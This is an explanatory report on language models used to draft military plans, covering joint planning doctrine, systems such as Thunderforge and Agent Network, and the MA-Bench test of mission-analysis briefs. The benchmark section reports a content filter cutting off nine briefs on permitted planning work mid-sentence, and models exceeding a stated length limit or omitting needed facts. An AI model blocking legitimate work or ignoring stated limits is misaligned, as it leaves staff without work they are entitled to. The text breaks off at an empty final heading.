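# Language models that draft military plans and courses of action

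## How a military staff makes a plan

A military plan sets out how a force will carry out a task, including which units do what, where, when and why. In a large headquarters, the commander rarely writes the plan alone. Staff officers gather information, work out several options, test them and write the orders, while the commander guides the work, chooses an option and signs the orders. Since 2023, armed forces have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for some of the drafting that staff officers used to do, though a commander still approves the result. One example is Thunderforge, a US Defense Department planning project.

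Speed is the usual reason for using AI in military planning. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, argue that longer-range weapons, faster movement and wider areas of operation make planning by hand increasingly difficult. They sketch software for every stage from the first mission analysis to the choice of an option, though they concede that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature existing systems are. Pfaff and Hickey (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture*, expect AI to help American headquarters develop options faster. Both proposals keep the planning process that officers already use.

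### The seven steps

US joint headquarters, which command forces from more than one service, follow the Joint Planning Process, set out in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* dates the latest known revision to December 2020, but the full list of joint publications requires a military login, so a newer one may exist. The Army has two planning manuals of its own. ADP 5-0, *The Operations Process*, gives the principles, and FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), gives the procedure. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft, dates ADP 5-0 to 31 July 2019. The current edition of FM 5-0 appears to be from November 2024.

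An invented mission illustrates what each member of the staff does. An armed group is moving down from the hills toward a port where 600 foreign residents live, and a joint task force has to evacuate them. The task force has a ship offshore, eight helicopters with twenty seats each, some landing boats and a battalion of infantry.

Planning initiation, the first step, begins when direction arrives from above. Here the order sets a deadline of 72 hours and forbids the force to cross a nearby border. The commander reads the order, gives the staff a timetable for planning and tells them what matters most. The staff forms a planning team, normally under its plans or operations directorate, and collects maps, intelligence reports and lists of available units.

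The second step is mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on this step, describes it as the first in which the staff produces its own judgments. Planners list the specified tasks, which are stated in the order (evacuate the residents), and the implied tasks, which are unstated but necessary (find the residents, check who they are). The essential tasks are the ones that decide whether the mission succeeds. Planners separate constraints, which require the force to do something (meet the deadline), from restraints, which forbid something (crossing the border). They also separate facts from assumptions. For example, nobody has checked the harbor for mines, but to continue planning, the staff must assume that boats can use it.

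Meanwhile the intelligence officers estimate what the armed group could do and what it will probably do. Park and colleagues stress that this estimate matters greatly, because the staff builds its own plan around the enemy moves it expects. The staff then briefs the commander on the tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and missing information, and ends with the mission restated in one sentence: the task force evacuates 600 foreign residents from the port within 72 hours to keep them out of the fighting. The commander approves or rewrites that sentence and adds the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state. Here the end state is that every resident is aboard the ship, the troops have left and the town is undamaged. Any mistakes the staff makes at this stage carry over into every later step.

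In the third step, course of action (COA) development, the planning team produces the options. In COA A, the residents fly from a sports field to the ship, starting at dawn, while one company of infantry guards the field. In COA B, the whole battalion lands first to block the only bridge on the road from the hills, and then the residents leave by boat. The commander sees a sketch and a written account of each and may drop one, merge the two or ask for a third.

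The fourth step is analysis and wargaming. An intelligence officer plays the armed group, other officers play the task force, and they talk through each option move by move. In COA A, the helicopters complete two trips before a mortar team reaches a hill above the field, which leaves 280 people on the ground. The staff adds a fallback route through the harbor. In COA B, the bridge holds, but the first resident does not leave for eighteen hours, and the soldiers at the bridge come under fire. Planners call fallbacks like the harbor route *branches*. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a summary of the Marines' version of the method, lists them among the step's main products. The commander may watch the game or see only its results.

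The last three steps are comparison, approval and writing. The staff scores the options against each other and recommends one. The commander chooses an option, changes it, or sends the staff back to work. In the seventh step, the staff turns the chosen option into a plan or an order with times, routes, radio frequencies and a task for each unit. The commander signs this document, which is the only one the company that walks to the bridge will see.

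The steps are less orderly in practice than on paper. *Joint Planning* describes the process as recursive, so a problem found late can force the staff to redo earlier work. If divers report mines in the harbor on the second morning, the assumption from mission analysis no longer holds, and the staff must revise both options because A now depends on the harbor as well. Commanders are still clearly responsible for the result under the manual, which says that "Commanders own the planning process." They must take part throughout, while planners develop possible solutions to the problem set out in the guidance.

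The Army's military decision-making process (MDMP) also has seven steps and follows the same sequence as the joint process. The first step is receipt of the mission, which corresponds to planning initiation in the joint version. The next five are mission analysis and the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, the Army's reference guide for staffs, calls the last step "orders production, dissemination and transition." An officer who has learned one method can follow the other without much trouble.

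### What counts as a course of action

A course of action (COA) is one possible way of carrying out the mission, described in enough detail to show who does what, where, when and why. "Go by sea" is too vague to be a course of action, but COA B is one because it gives the battalion a place, a time, a task and a reason for the task.

Before the staff spends hours wargaming an option, it checks the option against five screening criteria. The joint manual uses "adequate" where the Army uses "suitable", but the tests are otherwise much the same. Each option in the right-hand column fails one of the five criteria.

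| Criterion | What an option needs in order to pass | An option for the port that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate (Army: suitable) | It accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance | Troops ring the residents' quarter and guard it until the fighting passes; nobody leaves |
| Feasible | The force can do it with the time, space and means it has | Large transport aircraft take everyone in one lift, from a runway too short for them |
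| Acceptable | The result justifies the cost and the risk, and the action is lawful | The ship shells an inhabited village to slow the armed group |
| Distinguishable | It differs in substance from the other options | COA A again, from a field 300 meters away |
| Complete | It covers all the tasks from start to finish | Boats take off the residents, and no unit has the task of bringing out the last soldiers |

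These checks call for different kinds of work. Feasibility is partly arithmetic: eight helicopters with twenty seats each carry 160 people a trip, so moving 600 people takes four trips. Acceptability is a judgment about how much risk a result is worth, which no calculation can settle. Distinguishability is the only check that concerns the set of options, so a staff needs more than one option to apply it. Three versions of the same option fail even if each is sound.

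*Joint Planning* gives a partly political reason for developing real alternatives. Situations change quickly and national leaders want room to maneuver, so commanders owe them a range of options, each with its costs, casualties, risks, timeline, resources and chance of success. A second reason applies at every level: a drawback of one option is hard to see until another option avoids it. Comparing COA A with COA B shows that A is quick but lacks a guarded road, and that B's eighteen-hour wait is avoidable. The rejected option can also be useful later, because a staff that has already worked out the harbor route can switch to it if the sports field comes under fire.

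The options a staff presents also determine what the commander gets to decide. A commander given one option can accept or reject it. Given two that differ in substance, the commander can decide how to conduct the operation, such as whether to favor speed or protection. Two nearly identical options only appear to offer that choice.

Developing several courses of action takes time, however, and staffs have little of it in a crisis. Army commanders in a hurry may direct the staff to develop only one. Researchers disagree about how often staffs seriously compare their options even when they have time.

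### The decision matrix

In step five, staffs often compare the options with a decision matrix, a table that scores each option on each evaluation criterion. *ATP 5-0.2-1* includes a sample. The evaluation criteria are separate from the five screening criteria and are used to rank the options that remain after screening has removed those that should not go forward. Suppose the staff uses two evaluation criteria, speed and protection (of both the force and the residents), and a scale on which 3 is best.

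| | Speed | Protection | Total, equal weights | Total, protection weighted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA A (helicopters) | 3 | 1 | 3 + 1 = **4** | 3 + (3 × 1) = **6** |
| COA B (bridge, then boats) | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = **3** | 1 + (3 × 2) = **7** |

With equal weights, A wins by 4 to 3. Tripling the weight on protection makes B win by 7 to 6, even though the port, the armed group and the helicopters are the same in both columns. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely chooses the plan. If *w* is the weight on protection and speed keeps a weight of 1, A totals 3 + *w* and B totals 1 + 2*w*, so the two tie at *w* = 2 and B leads above that.

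The scores matter as much as the weights. If one officer rates A's protection at 2 instead of 1, because the fallback through the harbor seems good enough, A wins under both weightings, by 5 to 3 and by 9 to 7. A speed score of 3 against 1 records an opinion that A is a good deal faster, not that it is three times as fast, but adding the scores treats them as measurements. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the field manual that then covered planning, contained errors in how to weight evaluation criteria, which were corrected in April 2016.

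One safeguard is to fix the criteria before anyone knows which option they favor. *The Marine Corps Planning Process* makes the commander's evaluation criteria an input to the wargame, so they are set before the results are known. Another safeguard is that the commander doesn't have to follow the total score. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, joint doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations. A commander who decides that no score captures the risk of 280 people being stranded under mortar fire can order B even if the matrix favors A.

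### Language models and agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training makes it follow instructions. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on all the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same prompt can produce different drafts.

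Military manuals are largely public, so models have generally been trained on them, along with staff templates. A user can also paste the relevant pages into the prompt, which helps when the training text included an outdated edition. The order for a new operation must go in the prompt, because it did not exist when the developers trained the model. In their test, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave every model one prompt that named twelve parts of a mission analysis, followed by a packet of planning documents: the initiating order, intelligence summaries, lists of enemy and friendly forces, a country study, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. Each packet held ten to twelve documents and between 36,000 and 243,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. The model had to return a brief of at most 3,000 words.

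When the documents are too long for one prompt, a retrieval program can search them and copy in the passages that seem relevant. The model then works from those passages and may not receive a restraint that the search missed. Format also causes problems, because much of a staff's information is in map overlays, slides and spreadsheets, on networks with different levels of classification. Pfaff and Hickey treat clean, structured data as a condition for these systems to work.

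An agent is a language model that software has set up to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools and a fixed role. The role is text in the prompt, such as an instruction to act as the logistics officer. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a document search, a distance calculator or a combat simulation, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. For the port, a logistics agent could look up the number of helicopters and seats, use a calculator to work out the number of trips, and pass "four trips" to a second agent that is drafting COA A. If the packet gives the wrong number of seats, the second agent receives the wrong number of trips, with no sign in the wording that it is wrong.

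## Thunderforge and other planning systems since 2023

### A trial at a Marine Corps school

One of the first public trials of a language model in military planning took place at the School of Advanced Warfighting, where the US Marine Corps trains officers as planners. Jensen and Tadross (2023), who described the trial in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, knew of no earlier use of this kind. Neither was a neutral observer, since Jensen taught at the school and Tadross managed defense accounts at Scale AI, which supplied the model. A volunteer team from Scale gave the model doctrine manuals, published intelligence, academic work on deterrence, and the adversary's doctrine, and named the result Hermes.

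Each team of students had to design peacetime operations, activities and investments across a whole region that would deter an adversary from attacking. Before the exercise, Scale's staff taught the students how the model used its reference texts and how to question it. During the exercise, the staff recorded what the students asked.

Students asked Hermes many nonmilitary questions, such as about economic links across the region, or election dates and Chinese infrastructure projects in a particular country. They also asked about doctrine, including what a joint blockade is and how a certain country uses diesel submarines. The answers helped them work out what the adversary might do. Students also used Hermes to suggest where and when one side might gain an advantage, and to refine their courses of action. Most of this work is part of mission analysis, and the students still wrote the plans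 themselves.

Jensen and Tadross concluded that officers must spend time with the programmers, because outsiders don't know what planners need. They also warned that people must still check the answers, because models invent facts and planners who rely on the output alone may only find support for what they already believed. They wrote that Hermes was very good on doctrine, but that language models tended to make mistakes with distances and counting. This was a serious weakness for planning, though agents can now use a calculator for such tasks.

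The trial is better evidence of what planners want from a model than of whether the model improves their plans. Jensen and Tadross called it a pilot, "only illustrative of the art of the possible." They learned about the students' experiences through informal discussions and reported neither scores for the finished plans nor a comparison with teams that worked without Hermes. They wanted later versions to include historical cases and map symbols. They also wanted a classified version holding existing war plans, because planners write most of those plans in isolation from one another.

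### What the Pentagon asked for and what it bought

In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, went looking for a system that would do far more than answer questions. DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* gives the list of requirements. DIU wanted software that could:

- take in large amounts of material in many formats, summarize it and pick out patterns
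- draft operations plans, concept plans (which are less detailed) and operations orders
- wargame courses of action automatically against the adversary's likely moves
- compare the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each course of action

DIU also wanted staff to be able to review, change and compare what the software produced. For the port evacuation, such a system would read the order and the intelligence reports, wargame COA A and COA B against the armed group, list the strengths of each, and draft the order for whichever one the commander chose. These tasks cover most of the seven steps. DIU described the purpose more modestly as helping human planners and "ultimately aiding in generating options."

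Companies needed experience on classified networks and employees with top-secret clearances. A working prototype could lead to a production contract that any part of the department could use, and DIU warned that this contract might be much larger than the first.

On 5 March 2025 DIU announced that Scale AI had won the prototype contract. Anduril, a defense technology company, would contribute Lattice, a platform that combines data from drones and other sensors and can run models and simulations. Microsoft would contribute language models. Accounts differ on whether Scale would supply models too. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) lists models from both Scale and Microsoft, while Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) credits Microsoft with the "state of the art" language technology and describes Anduril as building Scale's "LLM capability" into Lattice. DIU did not disclose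 the contract's value.

The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command, which plans for a possible war with China, and European Command, which plans for one with Russia. Their plans cover whole theaters and thousands of units, so the port evacuation would be a small job for either. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, DIU expected the commands to start with campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment. If the system worked, other commands would get it later.

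Collecting information takes up most of the time that DIU hoped to save. Breaking Defense describes staff officers spending hundreds of hours gathering unit readiness reports, transport timetables, bridge load limits and spare parts stocks from computer systems that don't work together. DIU and Scale told the outlet that Thunderforge would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action. Judging by earlier military experiments, Breaking Defense expected the language models mainly to pull details out of written reports and produce drafts for staff officers to review.

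DIU and Scale's announcements are less clear about how far Thunderforge would propose options of its own. MeriTalk quotes the contract announcement as promising agents that "refine proposed courses of action", which leaves open who proposes them. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from a 2025 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes agents that criticize war plans, each from the standpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. Later the agents would also search internal databases and run military simulations to create large numbers of scenarios. DIU had asked for help both with finding weaknesses in a staff's plan and with supplying the plan itself, in which case the staff would no longer be its author.

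Tadross, by then the head of Scale's public-sector business, told the magazine that the system should move an officer from being "in the loop", managing a single process closely, to being "on the loop", judging the options that the agents generate. The officer then sees less of how the agents arrived at each option. Bryce Goodman, who led the program for DIU, admitted that this carries a risk, because language models can produce plans that seem thoughtful but have no coherent reasoning behind them. The article's example, a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia, would be obviously wrong on a map, but smaller errors are much easier to miss.

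### Thunderforge in use

Indo-Pacific Command was already using a large language model in February 2025, a month before the Thunderforge award. Its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, called the command "an AI-enabled headquarters" that month and said the model was helping commanders make decisions but did not replace those decisions, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. He did not name the model or describe a plan it had helped write.

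The first documented use of Thunderforge was in that year's Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which the command's headquarters and its subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One, in *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), that the first half of the exercise, in April, had used AI tools that were already available. The second half, due to start within days, would add Thunderforge for modeling, simulation and assessing courses of action. "We're using it now for courses-of-action assessment," Stephenson said of the language model. He hoped it would later help the staff follow a battle as it happened.

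The IEEE Spectrum article confirms that the command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, probably the second half of Pacific Sentry. It describes the project as still in its early stages. Neither account reports a result, such as how many weaknesses the agents found, how many of those were real or whether the staff changed a plan because of them. Public sources indicate that a headquarters used part of the system to assess options in an exercise, but they contain much less about drafting plans and orders, which was also on DIU's list.

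By late 2026, most claims about Thunderforge's progress came from its maker, Scale AI. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored Scale page on Defense One's website, advertises "real-world results" from both commands. The 36% figure comes from a test of mission analysis. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest of 6 October, reports that both commands now have the technology, but it takes much of its account from the same Scale page and so adds little independent confirmation.

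Officials have said less about Thunderforge. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 about a tool for supply decisions at Indo-Pacific Command and a joint project on AI agents at European Command, but his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) does not mention Thunderforge. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration* (2026) also leaves it out. These omissions are weak evidence of trouble, since DIU, not Stanley's office, ran the contract. The Pentagon is still interested in Scale, and in May 2026 it gave the company a $500 million contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the size of a deal from the previous September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

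Thunderforge has therefore probably moved beyond a demonstration at both headquarters. It is not publicly known whether planners there use it for real war plans or, if so, for which steps.

### Maven, Agent Network and GenAI.mil

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is much more widely used than Thunderforge and has a different purpose. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship tracking and classified intelligence in one display, and how image-recognition models mark possible targets and other objects of interest. Maven grew out of a project that began in 2017, before large language models were useful to military staffs. In May 2026, Stanley put the number of Maven users at more than 50,000.

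Maven mainly organizes information for planners. In the port example, it would show where the armed group and the helicopters are, but the staff would still have to think of the bridge. Headquarters can also build other tools on top of it. Stanley's office and European Command turned it into a shared command-and-control platform that replaces the older map display of friendly and enemy forces. They are now developing agents on it for decisions and routine processes.

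NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and it reached full operational capability in August 2026. This means that the intended users have the system and can operate and maintain it, but the milestone does not measure whether it improves their plans. If the NATO version works like the American one, it mainly organizes information, with planning tools as a possible addition.

NATO has separately tested language models in a wargame. The Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment the centre held in Stavanger, Norway, on 28 November 2025. The organizers used AI in every part of the wargame at once to find out whether people and models could work together and what a headquarters would need before using models in training and planning. This was the centre's first experiment of its kind and took place in a training centre, so it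 does not show that NATO commands let models draft their plans.

Agent Network comes closer to proposing options. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects", the priorities in the AI strategy it had published in January. Indo-Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command are partners, and the main contractors are Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department), officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders "clearly presented options" within seconds. The commander makes every decision, and the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Perez, reporting for MeriTalk, adds that officials expect the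 agents to recommend courses of action and support operational planning.

An "option" in this announcement may be much smaller than a course of action in the doctrinal sense, since most of the official text concerns targeting. During the port evacuation, agents of this kind might detect a mortar team on its way to the hill above the sports field and give the commander two ways of stopping it. That would be useful, but a course of action has to cover the whole evacuation, and the Pentagon has not shown Agent Network producing one. A staff also takes hours to wargame an option, so if options reach the commander in seconds, as promised, they will be untested unless software has tested them.

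Agent Network's progress is also hard to judge. The department had set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its pace-setting projects. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that it had missed the deadline and had not said where the projects stood. An intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One, in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. In November the Pentagon renamed the office in charge the Super Intelligence Office, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's existing programs continue.

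GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal to commercial AI models, has by far the most users. Stanley counted more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 agents in May 2026. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts the number of users at 1.5 million by August. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of that month.

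GenAI.mil drafts whatever its users ask for, which could include a mission statement, three courses of action or a complete order. It is not a planning system, and Stanley's examples were searches of the US legal code and advice on the law of armed conflict. The published figures do not separate planning from other office work, so an unknown amount of plan drafting may happen on GenAI.mil, outside the dedicated planning programs. Stanley reported that the department had trained just over 30,000 people, or only about one user in forty.

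The models underlying these systems also change quickly. Kane and Chaudhry note that the January strategy requires the department to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. Until May 2026 a single vendor supplied frontier models for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. After a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of its Claude model, the department raised the number of vendors to eight. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. A staff that has learned where one model tends to go wrong has to learn this again for the next, and a test of a planning tool may be out of date as soon as the tool's model is replaced.

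### Planning in the 2026 Iran war

Operation Epic Fury, the war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026, was the first large test of these systems in combat. Most official disclosures concern targeting. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets. The best-documented use in planning comes from Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and wounded personnel around the world for the other commands.

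When the war began, the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building to the floor of its operations center. Officers there brought them problems, and the engineers had 24 hours to build a first working version of a tool, which they then improved as the officers used it. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that they had built roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks and that some were still in use months later.

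One tool searched incoming State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect the command, such as reports that a country had restricted overflights or access to its bases. Planners treat a restricted overflight as a restraint, and they need to know about it before they can judge whether a route is feasible. Previously, people had to search hundreds of pages to find this information. A second tool summarized the last 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements, including how many were late, when the commander asked for an update each morning. It took about fifteen seconds. Samuelson said a team of four or five people had previously spent hours on this work.

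Both tools organized information so the staff could start its analysis sooner, but people still had to decide what the late aircraft meant for the next day's schedule. The account comes from the official responsible for the tools and contains no error rates. How often the first tool missed a relevant cable matters more than how fast it ran, because a planner who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

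Models may also have done work closer to planning itself, but the evidence lacks detail. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had enlisted AI companies to speed up and improve its war planning, including through a partnership with Anthropic that began in 2024. Neither that partnership nor Samuelson's account shows that a language model drafted a course of action or an order that a commander then approved in the war. The lack of evidence might equally be due to secrecy or to models not being used this way.

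### China and other countries

Evidence on individual countries other than the United States is limited, even for China, whose forces are the main reason Indo-Pacific Command gives for its hurry. In 2025 Defense One quoted a report by Strider Technologies, a business intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. They found that Chinese AI companies were increasingly developing products for security uses, including "AI-assisted decision making and combat simulation", and that some had already sold to parts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

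Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project inferred that China was building more capable AI into its military systems. Their finding is plausible, but it concerns what companies offer and what the PLA buys. It does not identify a Chinese headquarters that plans with a language model, or show whether the software drafts plans, proposes options or only sorts reports. Both organizations are also American and describe a rival from the outside. The public evidence is weaker still for countries other than the United States and China. NATO's experiment in Stavanger tested an alliance's training center, so it is not evidence about a national staff.

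## Drafting the mission analysis

Most documented uses of language models so far, such as the students' questions to Hermes and the cable summaries at Transportation Command, help a staff gather material for its mission analysis. A model can also write the analysis itself. Mistakes in the analysis are serious because the staff checks its later work against it.

Suppose a model drafts the brief for the port evacuation and leaves out the implied task of checking who the residents are. The planners take their list of tasks from the brief, so an option in which nobody checks identities passes the screening test for completeness. The officers who wargame that option don't play out the check, and the final order doesn't assign it to any unit. The company guarding the sports field discovers the omission when 900 people turn up for 600 places.

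An assumption that the draft records as a fact can do as much damage. If the brief lists the harbor as free of mines, nobody sends divers to check, even though COA B and the fallback for COA A both depend on the harbor being clear. The officer who plays the armed group in the wargame also works from the brief's estimate of the enemy. Staffs may also propose the criteria for comparing options at this stage, so a draft that omits protection biases the decision matrix toward the helicopters. The staff can correct the analysis when new information arrives, but only if someone notices that it contradicts the brief.

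### How MA-Bench works

The most detailed public test of this step is MA-Bench, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains ten invented crises involving real countries and geography. In one, Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, after Russia and China vetoed a United Nations resolution. The staff must also prepare plans for landing troops and changing the regime, in case national leaders later ask for them. A good brief keeps these plans separate from the protective operation, since mixing them would support the accusation that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. The packets also contain unconfirmed reports and contradictory figures, and a brief earns credit for recognizing them.

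Military planning experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no requirements, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Of these, 1,100 describe something the brief should contain, and each has a weight of 9, 5 or 2 depending on its importance. The other 157 each describe a specific mistake, for which a brief loses 5 or 9 points. In one crisis, for example, the intelligence summary gives only moderate confidence that an Iranian proxy was responsible, and a brief that presents this as confirmed loses 9 points.

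Twenty models wrote at least three briefs for each crisis. Another language model, GPT-5.6, then judged each brief against the requirements without seeing the packet. It gave no partial credit, so a brief that named two of three required items failed that requirement. The score is

S = (M − E) / T

where M is the total weight of the positive requirements the brief meets, E is the total weight of the wrong moves it makes, and T is the total weight of all the positive requirements.

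A small version for the port could have three positive requirements: the ban on crossing the border (9), the identity check (5) and the times of high tide (2). T is therefore 16. A brief that includes the border ban and the tides but omits the identity check has M = 9 + 2 = 11. If it also records the harbor as free of mines, a mistake with a penalty of 9, it scores (11 − 9)/16 = 0.125. Without that mistake, it would score 11/16, or about 0.69. A perfect brief scores 1, a blank page scores 0, and a brief that makes the mistake and meets no requirement scores −9/16.

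The weights are a matter of opinion, but they hardly affect how the models rank. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted the items each model got right without weighting them, the ranking stayed almost the same.

### What the models found and what they left out

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, counting both requirements met and wrong moves avoided. Its weighted score was 0.57. Grok 4.6 followed with 0.54 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.51, while the lowest of the twenty models scored 0.30. Because the test covers only ten crises, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08. That is precise enough to distinguish the top models from the bottom ones, but not to show which of the top models is best.

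Models did better when the packet gave the answer more directly. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated, 49% of those that needed facts from several places, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. Every model showed this decline. In the port example, the number of helicopters would be a stated fact, working out that 600 people need four trips would require combining facts, and recognizing that a mortar on the hill would end the airlift would be an inference.

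These groups aren't always clearly separate. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues class as an inference the need to keep regime-change planning apart from the protective operation, although it appears almost word for word in the packet. Some failures in the lowest group may therefore be failures to find a sentence in a long packet.

The results also differed by part of the brief. For each part, the table gives the share of positive requirements that the same sixteen models met and an example of what that part might contain for the port.

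| Part of the brief | Requirements met | Example for the port |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% | The 72-hour deadline and the ban on crossing the border |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% | Why national leaders want the residents out |
| Restated mission | 55% | The mission in one sentence |
| Known facts | 49% | Eight helicopters with twenty seats each |
| Operational environment and threat | 48% | The armed group's likely route to the port |
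| Risk | 46% | Mortar fire on the sports field |
| Assumptions | 42% | Boats can use the harbor |
| Tasks | 42% | Find the residents and check who they are |
| Forces and resources | 41% | Four helicopter trips for 600 people |
| Objectives and criteria for comparing options | 39% | Speed and protection |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% | Watch the hill; switch to the harbor if a mortar team reaches it |
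| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% | Whether there are mines in the harbor |

Models did best on parts they could carry over from the order and worst on parts that look ahead to the commander's decisions. This gap is serious in a plan for the port, because a commander who hasn't asked about the mines may not learn of them until the airlift has stopped.

One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian had such a gap. The brief included the sensible question of whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but not whether the plans for going ashore were ready. It also didn't connect either issue to the recommendation the commander would have to make to national leaders. Elsewhere it listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses and called for publishing evidence of the killings, but it didn't use the facts it contained to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the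 regime's hold on power.

Models also left out plain facts. One paragraph of the packet for Gulf Guardian names seven governments that had offered help or were willing to receive refugees. The same brief cited that paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", which is of little use to an officer who has to call the embassies. Another of the model's briefs on the same crisis named all seven within the limit, so the facts a staff gets can vary from one draft to the next.

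Omissions like these made up most of the failures. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted 31,882 failed requirements by keywords in the judge's explanations. They counted 60% as omissions, 8% as incomplete answers, and fewer than 2% as incorrect or unsupported statements. They could not classify 28% this way, so the true share of omissions may well be higher. Omissions can be hard for a reviewing officer to catch, because the draft may contain no incorrect sentence.

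Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the models rarely wrote anything that the judge could mark wrong using the requirements. The test's design partly explains this result. A brief meets a positive requirement by including something, so it usually fails by leaving that thing out. The judge also had no packet to compare the brief with, and so could catch an invented bridge only if an expert had written a requirement that the invention contradicted. The test is therefore good evidence that models leave out much of what planners want, but weaker evidence that what they write is accurate.

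Accuracy looks worse on the 157 items that cover wrong moves. By the judge's count, models made the listed mistake in 27% of the cases where they could have, or about four times per brief. The rate was 59% for decision points, though that figure rests on only 54 verdicts. Among the other parts of the brief, it was highest for known facts, at 44%, where one mistake is to treat an unconfirmed report as established. Leaving things out and getting things wrong are partly separate weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, for example, made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth overall.

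### Longer briefs and interrupted ones

Some omissions occurred because the testers cut off anything past 3,000 words, roughly the length of a real staff brief. The prompt stated this limit, but Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of its 30 briefs. The prompt listed known facts, forces and objectives last, so the cuts probably lowered the scores for those parts. The weakest results were on the commander's information needs and on decision points. The cuts don't explain these results, because briefs within the limit did just as poorly on both.

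Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.70. The models could evidently produce relevant material that they left out of the short version. A headquarters could ask for the long version, but GPT-6 Astra's averaged about 7,000 words, and reading it would take up part of the 72 hours. Planners have to choose what to leave out, and the short briefs test how well a model does this.

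More computation did little to improve scores. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates before it answers. Moving from the lowest level to the highest changed each model's score by at most 0.08, raising some scores and lowering others.

A content filter, which stops a model's output when software classifies the subject as unsafe, cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's fifty briefs in mid-sentence without explanation. It stopped all five briefs on one crisis and four of five on another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments as they were, which gave the model 0.43. Without those nine briefs it would have scored 0.51, level with Claude Opus 5. A version set up for military customers might have a different filter, but a staff needs to find that out before a crisis. If the tool stops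 halfway through the analysis for the port, officers have to write the rest themselves, with less time left than if they had worked by hand from the start.

### How reliable the grades are

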